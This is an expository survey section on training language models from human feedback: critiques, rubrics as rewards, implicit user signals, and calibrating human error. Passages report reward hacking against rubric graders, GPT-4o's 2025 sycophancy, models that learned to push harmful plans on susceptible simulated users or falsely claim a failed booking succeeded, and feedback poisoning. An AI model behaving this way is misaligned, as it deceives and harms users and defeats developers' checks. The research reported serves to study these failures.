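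CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. People preferred model-written critiques of naturally occurring errors to human-written ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also invented bugs, which could lead reviewers into mistakes they wouldn't have made alone. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones.

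Making CriticGPT search for more problems turned up more real bugs but also more invented ones. How much it should search depends on how the critique is used. A programmer can dismiss a false alarm after a quick look at the code, but a method that trains on every critique unchecked will also learn from the false alarms.

Newer systems, such as Song and colleagues' and Klissarov and colleagues', train a model to criticise itself without a human reviewer at that stage. Their results show that self-criticism leads to more correct final answers. But a model can reach a correct answer after a partly mistaken critique, so answer accuracy alone doesn't measure how many of the reported faults are real. Developers who plan to show such critiques to annotators should count real and invented faults separately, as the CriticGPT study did.

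## Descriptions, rules and rubrics

A critique of one answer may not help with the next. If a robot's owner says "you should have taken the left one", the robot learns what it should have done that time, but "red ones are valuable" lets it choose well among objects it has never seen, as long as it can tell which are red.

### Instructions and descriptions

An instruction such as "Take the left one" names an action, while a description such as "Red ones are valuable" gives the learner part of the reward function. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) worked out when each teaches more.

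In one task, a guide advises tourists who are picking mushrooms. Green adds 2 points to a mushroom's value, blue subtracts 2, spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. Suppose a tourist sees three mushrooms, none of them green, and the spotted red one is the best. The instruction "Take the spotted red one" earns the tourist a point here but doesn't help in a patch without that mushroom. The description "Green is worth 2" doesn't help with this choice, but it applies to the roughly three quarters of possible patches that contain a green mushroom.

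If the tourist will make H choices and the guide can see only the first, the advice is worth

(1/H) × reward from the visible choice + (1 − 1/H) × average reward from a later choice

Suppose an instruction earns 1 on the first choice and 0.2 on each later one, while a description earns 0.5 on the first and 0.8 on each later one (illustrative numbers). With one choice, the instruction earns more, 1 to 0.5. With two, the description has a slightly higher average per choice, 0.65 to 0.60, and with four its lead grows to 0.73 to 0.40.

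People's advice followed this pattern. Each of 99 participants advised 28 tourists, who would visit one, two or four patches. Participants chose one of nine instructions or one of 16 descriptions from menus. They favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting more.

### Why the speaker chose those words

A listener who hears "take the spotted red one" and asks why the guide picked that mushroom can infer that spots are probably good, which a literal listener would not learn. This inference uses the choice-set formula again, with everything the guide could have said as the choice set. The listener also has to estimate how many choices the guide had in mind, and an instruction suggests that the guide was thinking only of this patch.

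Sumers and colleagues tested both kinds of listener on the participants' 2,772 pieces of advice. The literal listener earned an average of 0.79 points per future choice, and the one that reasoned about the guide earned 0.94. Reasoning about the guide added 0.42 points on instructions but lost 0.07 on descriptions. The model assumed that guides would exaggerate if that helped the tourist, but people almost always chose true descriptions. When a guide said that spots were worth 1, for example, the model assigned a substantial probability to their being worth 2.

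A listener can also read too much into advice. In simulations for *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), a listener that took a remark about one patch as a general lesson did worse than a literal listener.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), let teachers type whatever they liked. 104 pairs of people played a game in which the learner had eight seconds to collect coloured shapes. Only the teacher could see what the shapes were worth, and after each round the teacher sent comments. Praise or criticism appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34% and instructions in 6%. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and move to praise as the learner improved. Instructions may have been rare because the best route was hard to put into words.

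Programs then took the learner's place. They worked out whether each message was positive or negative and which colours and shapes it concerned, then adjusted the estimated values of those features. One program also assumed that a message saying only "pink circles" meant that pink circles were good, and that features the teacher didn't mention mattered less. With live teachers, it earned 42.8% of the highest possible score. A program that took messages literally earned 34.7%, and human learners, who could also see their scores, earned 44.3%.

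Here the extra assumptions helped most with descriptions, raising the score from 40.6% to 58.2% when the programs learned from descriptions alone. The mushroom experiment found the opposite, probably because its menus made people state an exact value, whereas people typing freely leave things out.

Both experiments used features that are easy to see and name. *Show or Tell?* (2020) found that language is a more precise way to teach than demonstration, but loses more effectiveness when teacher and learner can't see the same things.

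### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric does for a language model's answers what "green is worth 2" does for mushrooms. An expert writes the weighted criteria, and a second model, the grader, checks them one by one. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the reward is

(sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever", and the rubric has these four criteria (the weights are illustrative):

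| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical care if the baby is under three months old | 4 | Met | Not met |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature | 3 | Met | Met |
| Recommends plenty of fluids | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Explains that infections cause most fevers | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 7/12 = 0.58 | 8/12 = 0.67 |

Answer B wins even though it omits the most important advice. If both answers appear in the same GRPO group, training makes answers like B more likely.

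Much of the research uses HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical advice. It has 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 physician-written criteria, each worth positive or negative points. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 3,500 of its prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. In the rubric runs below, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10, which generally worked better than the weighted sum.

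| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's score from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubrics | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

One generic rubric for all questions did worse than rubrics written for each question. GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and testing. Some of the same researchers later found it easy to exploit, so some of these gains may not be real improvements.

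### Human and machine authors

The table suggests that a model can write a rubric as well as a physician if it has a good answer to work from. Without one, it often misses the point of the question. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers, many of them chosen because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. The best model judges picked the right answer about 58% of the time with rubrics they wrote themselves, and about 85% with human-written rubrics. Generating more machine-written rubrics for each question hardly helped.

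One user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The machine-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that made up a rate of 3%. Another user wanted code to convert every possible database query from one language to another. The human-written rubric rewarded an answer that admitted this was unrealistic, while the machine-written one penalised such an answer as incomplete.

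Experts can save time by correcting a model's draft. In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 drafted 7,034 medical rubrics, which one physician revised and another checked. Three quarters of them needed only one such round. The work took 632 hours and cost $15,173, or just over $2 per rubric. Training on the rubrics raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench's hard questions from 5.2% to 22.9%.

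### Omitted criteria and easy points

Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that 90.2% of the weight in their machine-generated rubrics rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. They trained a model on medical questions with a strong grader, then had three frontier models compare its answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

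*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the mismatch between rubric scores and answer quality to adding up points. In its tests with edited answers to medical questions, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. After training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

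The researchers tried grouping related criteria and awarding a group's points only if the answer met every criterion in it. In the fever example, the first two criteria could form a group about emergencies and the other two a group about care at home. Answer A keeps its 7 points. Answer B loses its 3 points for the thermometer advice and drops to 5/12, or 0.42. In a fuller version, the researchers rewrote each group as one description and added a failure clause, a fault such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains.

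In the results below, coverage is the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria. The physicians' shared criteria, which training didn't use, test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user.

| Reward | Physicians' shared criteria | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
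| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups, rewritten, with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

In medicine, having the grader give a single score worked as well as the more elaborate method. In science, only the rewritten groups helped much. With every reward, the model ended below its starting score on the physicians' shared criteria. The groups' scores are still added together, so the model still got a higher reward by writing more, and its answers became about three times as long as before training. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset did much better, scoring 66.3 on the shared criteria, but it lowered scores on a medical exam and a science test by more than 5 points each.

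Another remedy is to test the rubric on examples whose quality is already known. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a language model wrote rubrics for sections of research papers. At first, experts' writing scored an average of 3.4 on these rubrics and a model's writing scored 7.6, partly because the rubrics gave credit for restating the whole paper. A second model repeatedly revised the instructions for writing the rubrics, using cases where the worse text had scored higher. The average then rose to 5.0 for the experts' writing and fell to 2.7 for the model's writing.

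### Wrong weights

Experts can also misjudge which criteria matter. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics with a five-member panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. In 10 of them, the criteria that the panel rated less necessary tended to have higher weights.

It is unclear how much this harms training. Changing the weights made little difference in the table above, and Gunjal and colleagues' model scored slightly higher when they removed the importance labels (38.8% compared with 37.2%). Even with weights, a long list of easy items can outweigh an essential one unless the essential item is worth more than all of them together.

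### Grader mistakes and answers written for the grader

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often training exploits the grader's mistakes by looking at criteria that the grader had just started marking as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these judgments early in training on medical tasks and 65% later. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the three models unanimously rejected 15–21% throughout.

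The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, assumed something the answer never said, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. Splitting a criterion such as "names the drug and its dose" into two would remove one opportunity for the first kind of mistake.

Models can also learn to persuade the grader directly. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly wrote that its answer satisfied the requirements, even when the required explanation was missing. Late in training, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so their scores no longer distinguished them. The paper regraded suspicious answers with a judge that had to quote the supporting text and give no credit for claims of success alone. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to prevent such exploitation by leaving out some criteria at random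 at each training step.

A developer can also stop training before the exploitation gets worse. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric describes. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked. The training grader's scores kept rising until about the end, so a developer couldn't have used them to tell when to stop.

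### When physicians disagree

A grader can't be more consistent than the people whose judgement it is meant to reproduce. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether answers met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, even though only two physicians judged most cases. Differences in strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, so removing the harshest and most lenient physicians would hardly reduce the disagreement.

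Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Rubric authors could therefore reduce some disagreement by adding missing details to a case, such as a baby's age. But missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest was specific to individual cases.

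## Signals from ordinary users

People who use a chatbot react to its answers without being paid, unlike physicians who write and check rubrics. They click thumbs up or thumbs down, complain, rephrase the question or close the window. These reactions concern real tasks and are very numerous, but nobody selected the users or told them what to judge.

### Thumbs, complaints and silence

Users rarely click rating buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of conversations between 372 Google developers and an internal coding assistant. The developers rated 0.6% of turns. A language model that judged the tone of their messages found approval or annoyance in about 8% of turns, and annoyance was about seven times as common as approval. The model's labels matched the researchers' own in 75% of the cases they checked.

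Much of the research on users' replies uses WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, whose creators offered free access to the model in exchange for the logs. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the users' messages. In 26.5% of them, the user retried a request with feedback, such as asking for more detail. Another 4.8% repeated the request without adding anything, and 1.25% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback.

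Other estimates differ widely. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang et al., 2024) used GPT-4 to detect satisfaction or dissatisfaction and found it in about 12.8% of WildChat's multi-turn conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the second message of 30. The hand-labelled sample is small, and the studies counted different things as feedback. Automatic detection is also unreliable. When GPT-4o-mini labelled every reply in a conversation as positive, negative or neither, it was right only 55% of the time.

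A chat that simply stops is the hardest signal to interpret, because the user may have got what they wanted or given up. Leaving the product altogether is a clearer sign of dissatisfaction, but it doesn't show which answer caused it. In the Google study, developers who sounded more negative were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the following four weeks (a correlation of 0.15 between tone and returning).

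### Rereading an answer after the reply

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on replies without first deciding which of them are complaints. Their method is a form of self-distillation in which the user's next message serves as the feedback:

1. Take the conversation so far, the model's answer and the user's next message.
2. Add the next message to the prompt, and tell the model to use it as a guide.
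3. Have the model reread the original answer and compute how probable each token is with the next message in view, and how probable it is without.
4. Give each token the advantage log( probability with the message / probability without it ).
5. Update the model by policy gradient, using these advantages.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model gives the comma after "YES" a probability of 60% without the complaint and 3% with it (the numbers are illustrative). The comma's advantage is log(0.03/0.60) = −3.0, so training makes the model more likely to stop after "YES". If the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 80% to 90%, the advantage of "YES" is +0.12 and training reinforces it slightly. A thumbs down on the whole answer would have penalized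 "YES" too.

Many follow-up messages have nothing to do with the previous answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an email to a teammate and then for the product of 27 and 4. Seeing the second request hardly changes the probability the model assigns to the email, so the advantages are close to zero and the model learns almost nothing.

The training data came from WildFeedback, the part of WildChat in which Shi and colleagues had found feedback. About 6,000 of its roughly 20,000 conversations ended after one answer, so they had no user reply to learn from. The other 14,000 yielded about 50,000 exchanges. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the trained models learned from reactions to other models' mistakes.

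The table gives scores before and after training. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a language model compares answers to general requests with a reference model's answers, and the score is corrected for length. IFEval tests whether answers follow precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
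| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B (after supervised fine-tuning) | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B (after DPO) | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Only Qwen3-8B improved clearly on everything. Qwen3-4B gained the most on AlpacaEval but got worse on the hard prompts, which cover mathematics and programming. Most changes in the Olmo models were too small to mean much. Kleine Buening and colleagues suspect that weaker models are worse at working out what a user's reply implies about their answer.

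The replies seem to matter, since Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9 when the researchers trained it to imitate the logged answers. Filtering also helped. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead of WildFeedback, its AlpacaEval score rose only to 50.7, and its score on the hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

The method minimises the reverse KL divergence, so it is open to Agrawal and colleagues' objection that a training step can lower the reward even if the model does better after reading the feedback. And the model may not do better after reading a user's reply.

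The same procedure can adapt a model to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, Qwen3-4B's summaries beat the untrained model's more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's preferences reversed, the model soon adapted. A larger Qwen model simulated the user and judged the results. Real people are likely to be less consistent.

### Extracting labels first

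Most other methods begin by turning the conversation into ordinary training data. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) describes using a language model to find more than 170,000 pieces of feedback in chat logs. The researchers then trained models to favour answers that users had praised and avoid those they had complained about. KTO can use such unpaired labels directly.

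Shi and colleagues use GPT-4 to build preference pairs from user messages. GPT-4 checks each message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision. It then summarises what the user seems to want and writes a new answer to fit. The new answer becomes the preferred one, and the answer that drew the complaint becomes the rejected one. The AlpacaEval 2.0 score of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, rose from 24.3 to 34.9 after training on these pairs.

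Much of that gain may not have come from the users. Shi and colleagues also trained Phi 3 on pairs in which GPT-4 wrote and judged every answer without user feedback, and the model scored 32.5. For Qwen 2, the pairs without user feedback worked slightly better (40.6 compared with 39.4). When the models being trained wrote the answers themselves, Qwen 2 scored 42.6 with user feedback and 38.3 without, but for Phi 3 the gap was only 1.8 points (29.0 compared with 27.2).

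Jin and colleagues also have the model rewrite its own answer in response to the complaint, and they discard rewrites that a reward model scores below the original. They found this kind of filtering essential. In a test on mathematics, simulated users pointed to the faulty step in 10,000 wrong solutions without correcting it, locating the error more precisely than most real users would. Training on the rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

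### Noisy replies or poor judges

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a user's complaint helps train a model. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to WildChat requests, either from the request alone or from the request, the original answer and the complaint. They then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models to imitate the new answers. GPT-4 graded the trained models' responses on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and on a sample of WildBench's longer, harder requests from real users.

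| What the model imitated | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

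Of the three kinds of training in the table, the one that used the complaints gave the best scores on the short questions and the worst on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes follows the requests less closely.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the graders are largely at fault. They took 500 good answers and had Gemini 3 Flash make four faulty versions of each, each with a different kind of error, such as a condition in a program changed from "true" to "false". They then had Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, revise the 2,000 faulty answers with or without a comment explaining what to fix. The comment raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from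 42.7% to 77.9% for Qwen3-8B. With complaints from real conversations, the share rose from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%, respectively.

The researchers then took the cases in which only the version written with feedback fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which version was better. For answers written by Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the fixed version 54.6% of the time on the planted errors and only 34% of the time on the real complaints. It tended to favour changes of style over corrections.

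The result for planted errors is convincing because the researchers knew what the error was. For real complaints, they used a language model to classify whether an answer had fixed the problem, and its labels agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The study also tested revisions rather than training, so it doesn't explain away the results in the table above. But a developer who relies on a language model to grade the outcome could easily throw out useful feedback.

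Many complaints shouldn't change the model's behaviour for everybody. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, the first recipe wasn't wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to check whether each complaint would apply to anyone asking the same question, and only 47.9% passed this check.

### Who responds

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 800 are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs up and 10% of the others click thumbs down, the developer sees 8 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down. Only 29% of the ratings are positive, although 80% of the users are satisfied. The developer could correct for this by dividing each count by its response rate, but can't work out those rates from the clicks alone.

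Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, point out that people who click feedback buttons are mostly very satisfied or very dissatisfied. In their simulations, the plain average of the clicks missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model that estimates response rates for each topic came within 4 to 13 points, but only when it started with good information about how often people click each button. Without that information, it missed by 22 to 33 points. A developer could get the information by asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied.

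Users also give more feedback on some subjects than others. Users of Meta's chatbot respond with a heart to about 0.1% of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that the hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. A model trained on hearts therefore learns little about what people want from other tasks, such as help with a spreadsheet.

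### Hearts and goodbyes

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which would receive a heart, treating all those without one as negative examples. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of this reward and their usual rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested it on real users. The usual rewards had weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
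|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to have one. The model learned to say goodbye, and with the highest weight it sometimes did so turn after turn while the user was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

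The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave. But hearts are a poor measure of whether an answer was useful.

Users sometimes approve of answers that a developer would want to prevent. Liu and colleagues found that people praised models for going along with harmful requests, often to encourage the models to continue.

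Users can also approve of a response before it leads to harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Anthropic's Claude might distort someone's beliefs, make their moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind occurring in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations on which users had submitted feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs up more often than average. Some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and immediately regretted it. A thumbs up given when the draft appeared would have recorded only that they liked it. The study can't show that the harmful part of a conversation caused the approval, since people who like to defer to a chatbot may also give a thumbs up more readily.

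### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were then using each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update after which GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes, which had each looked good when tested alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

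OpenAI's usual tests didn't reveal the new model's sycophancy. Scores on the company's own test sets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response and launched.

A trial that measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage is unlikely to expose a fault in a reward built from those same thumbs ratings. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and testing.

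By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had enough evidence to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to treat problems with personality, honesty and reliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials go well. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned early trials with volunteers and said it would give more weight to testers' impressions. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

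OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed the thumbs reward and kept the other changes, so it is unknown how much that reward contributed to the problem.

### Learning whom to manipulate

A model that can tell users apart can flatter some and not others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, using repeated rounds of KTO. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Most users gave good ratings to sound advice, but a minority, whose background described them as gullible or dependent on the therapist, gave good ratings when the model encouraged the harmful behavior.

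Even when only 2% of users belonged to this minority, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Suppose each user gives +1 for the kind of answer they like and −1 for the other kind. Giving everyone sound advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, encouraging everyone averages −0.96, and encouraging only the susceptible 2% averages 1.00. Training therefore pushes the model towards targeting the 2%, even though this raises the average by only 0.04. The model didn't need the word "gullible" to identify these users, since it also learned to target them from other differences in their backgrounds.

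In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues tried two main defences. They mixed standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could falsely reassure a developer. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but no version of the filter worked best in all of them. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

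Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, and they showed none when 2% of users were susceptible. Such tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Developers are more likely to find it by inspecting training conversations, especially those with users who give unusually high ratings.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice. The experiments therefore show what training will do if such users exist, but not how common they are. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, whereas a chatbot with a memory of its users has a great deal.

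### Poisoning, privacy and consent

Anyone can use a public chatbot, so anyone can try to influence its training. A group of users could praise dangerous answers until the model gives more of them, or teach it to misbehave only with people who fit a certain profile. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a sincere reply from a hostile one, and suggest adding principles to the prompt that interprets replies. Shi and colleagues instruct the model that writes the preferred answers to keep them safe. Han and colleagues tried to filter out hearts that rewarded unsafe answers, but this barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward. Limiting how much any one account can influence training would also make an attack harder.

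Chat logs contain medical, legal and romantic details, often about people who never used the chatbot. Self-distillation trains a model to write answers, not users' messages, but those answers may repeat details from the messages. Clear consent reduces the ethical problem but makes the sample less representative. WildChat's users accepted public logging in return for free access, and someone with an embarrassing medical question may well have gone elsewhere.

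## Measuring human error and combining kinds of feedback

Human feedback always contains some errors, so a learner has to decide how far to trust each form of it. In the choice formula, the reliability parameter β sets this trust. Suppose the owner of the robot with three paths across a room demonstrates path 3, which spares the carpet. If the robot assumes β = 2, its belief that the owner wants to protect the carpet rises from 0.50 to 0.98. If the owner's β is really 0.5, perhaps because the joystick is awkward, the belief should rise only to 0.73.

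Many systems use β = 1 for everything. A designer can instead measure β by asking people for feedback on tasks whose true reward the designer already knows.

### Calibration on known rewards

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose several reward functions and tell the person what each one rewards, such as a point for every carpeted square the robot avoids.
2. Have the person give every form of feedback under each reward, using the interface planned for the real task.
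3. For each form, find the β that makes the person's choices as probable as possible.
4. Infer the rewards from the feedback as if they were unknown, and check whether more feedback brings the answer closer to the truth.
5. On the real task, give each form its own β.

The third step is simple for comparisons between options that always differ by the same amount of reward:

β = log( right answers / wrong answers ) / difference in reward

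Someone who picks the better of two options that differ in value by 1 in 15 out of 20 trials has an estimated β of log(3), or about 1.1. Twenty answers leave a wide range of plausible values, from roughly 0.1 to 2.1. Someone who makes no mistakes gets an infinite estimate, so the designer has to set a ceiling.

For demonstrations, the best β makes the formula's predicted average reward match the average the person earned. If the three paths have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a person whose demonstrations earn 1.32 on average has a β of 0.5, and one who earns 1.85 has a β of 2. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 would divide β by 10, so the rewards used for calibration need to be on the same scale as those the robot will consider later.

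Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested calibration in small grid worlds where the colours of the squares set the reward (*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, 2022). For each form of feedback, their program fitted β to 20 pieces, five under each of four known rewards, and then inferred an unknown reward from five more. When simulated people made many mistakes, the fitted β worked much better than a default of 1 and about as well as the true value.

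Setting β too high did far more harm than setting it too low. Suppose the owner wants to protect the carpet but slips and demonstrates path 1. A robot that assumes β = 0.5 still gives the owner's true goal a probability of 27%, while one that assumes β = 2 gives it only 2%. If β is too low, the robot mainly learns more slowly. With an assumed β of 0.5, it needs four demonstrations of path 3 to become as sure as it would after one with β = 2. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low when there is no good estimate.

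They also ran a study with seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons under each of five known rewards. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard: the agent moved six times a second, and if the person didn't press a key in time, it kept moving in its last direction. Comparisons had no time limit, and the screen showed how long each path spent on each colour. To test each reward, the researchers fitted β using the other four.

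Fitting β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was clearest when the program could choose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). The study shows that using one β for every kind of feedback can be a mistake, but it can't show how large the difference usually is, because it had seven participants and its interface was built to cause errors.

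People may also err differently when they follow a table of points than when they pursue their own wishes. A designer can avoid this artificial task by estimating β and the reward together from ordinary feedback. But the formula contains only the product β × r, so a designer with one form of feedback can't distinguish a reliable person with weak preferences from an unreliable person with strong ones. With several forms, the designer can at least tell which form is more reliable.

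### Random and systematic errors

The parameter β describes random errors, which average out over many answers as long as people choose better options more often than worse ones. Systematic errors do not average out this way. If the owner wrongly thinks that path 1 goes round the carpet, they will demonstrate path 1 every time, and each demonstration will make the robot more confident that the carpet doesn't matter.

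*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* gives a good example of how to tell the two apart. The researchers trained agents on nine games, mostly using labels from a program that had access to the game's score, then repeated some of the training with labels from human contractors. The agents trained on the contractors' labels did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which points are rare.

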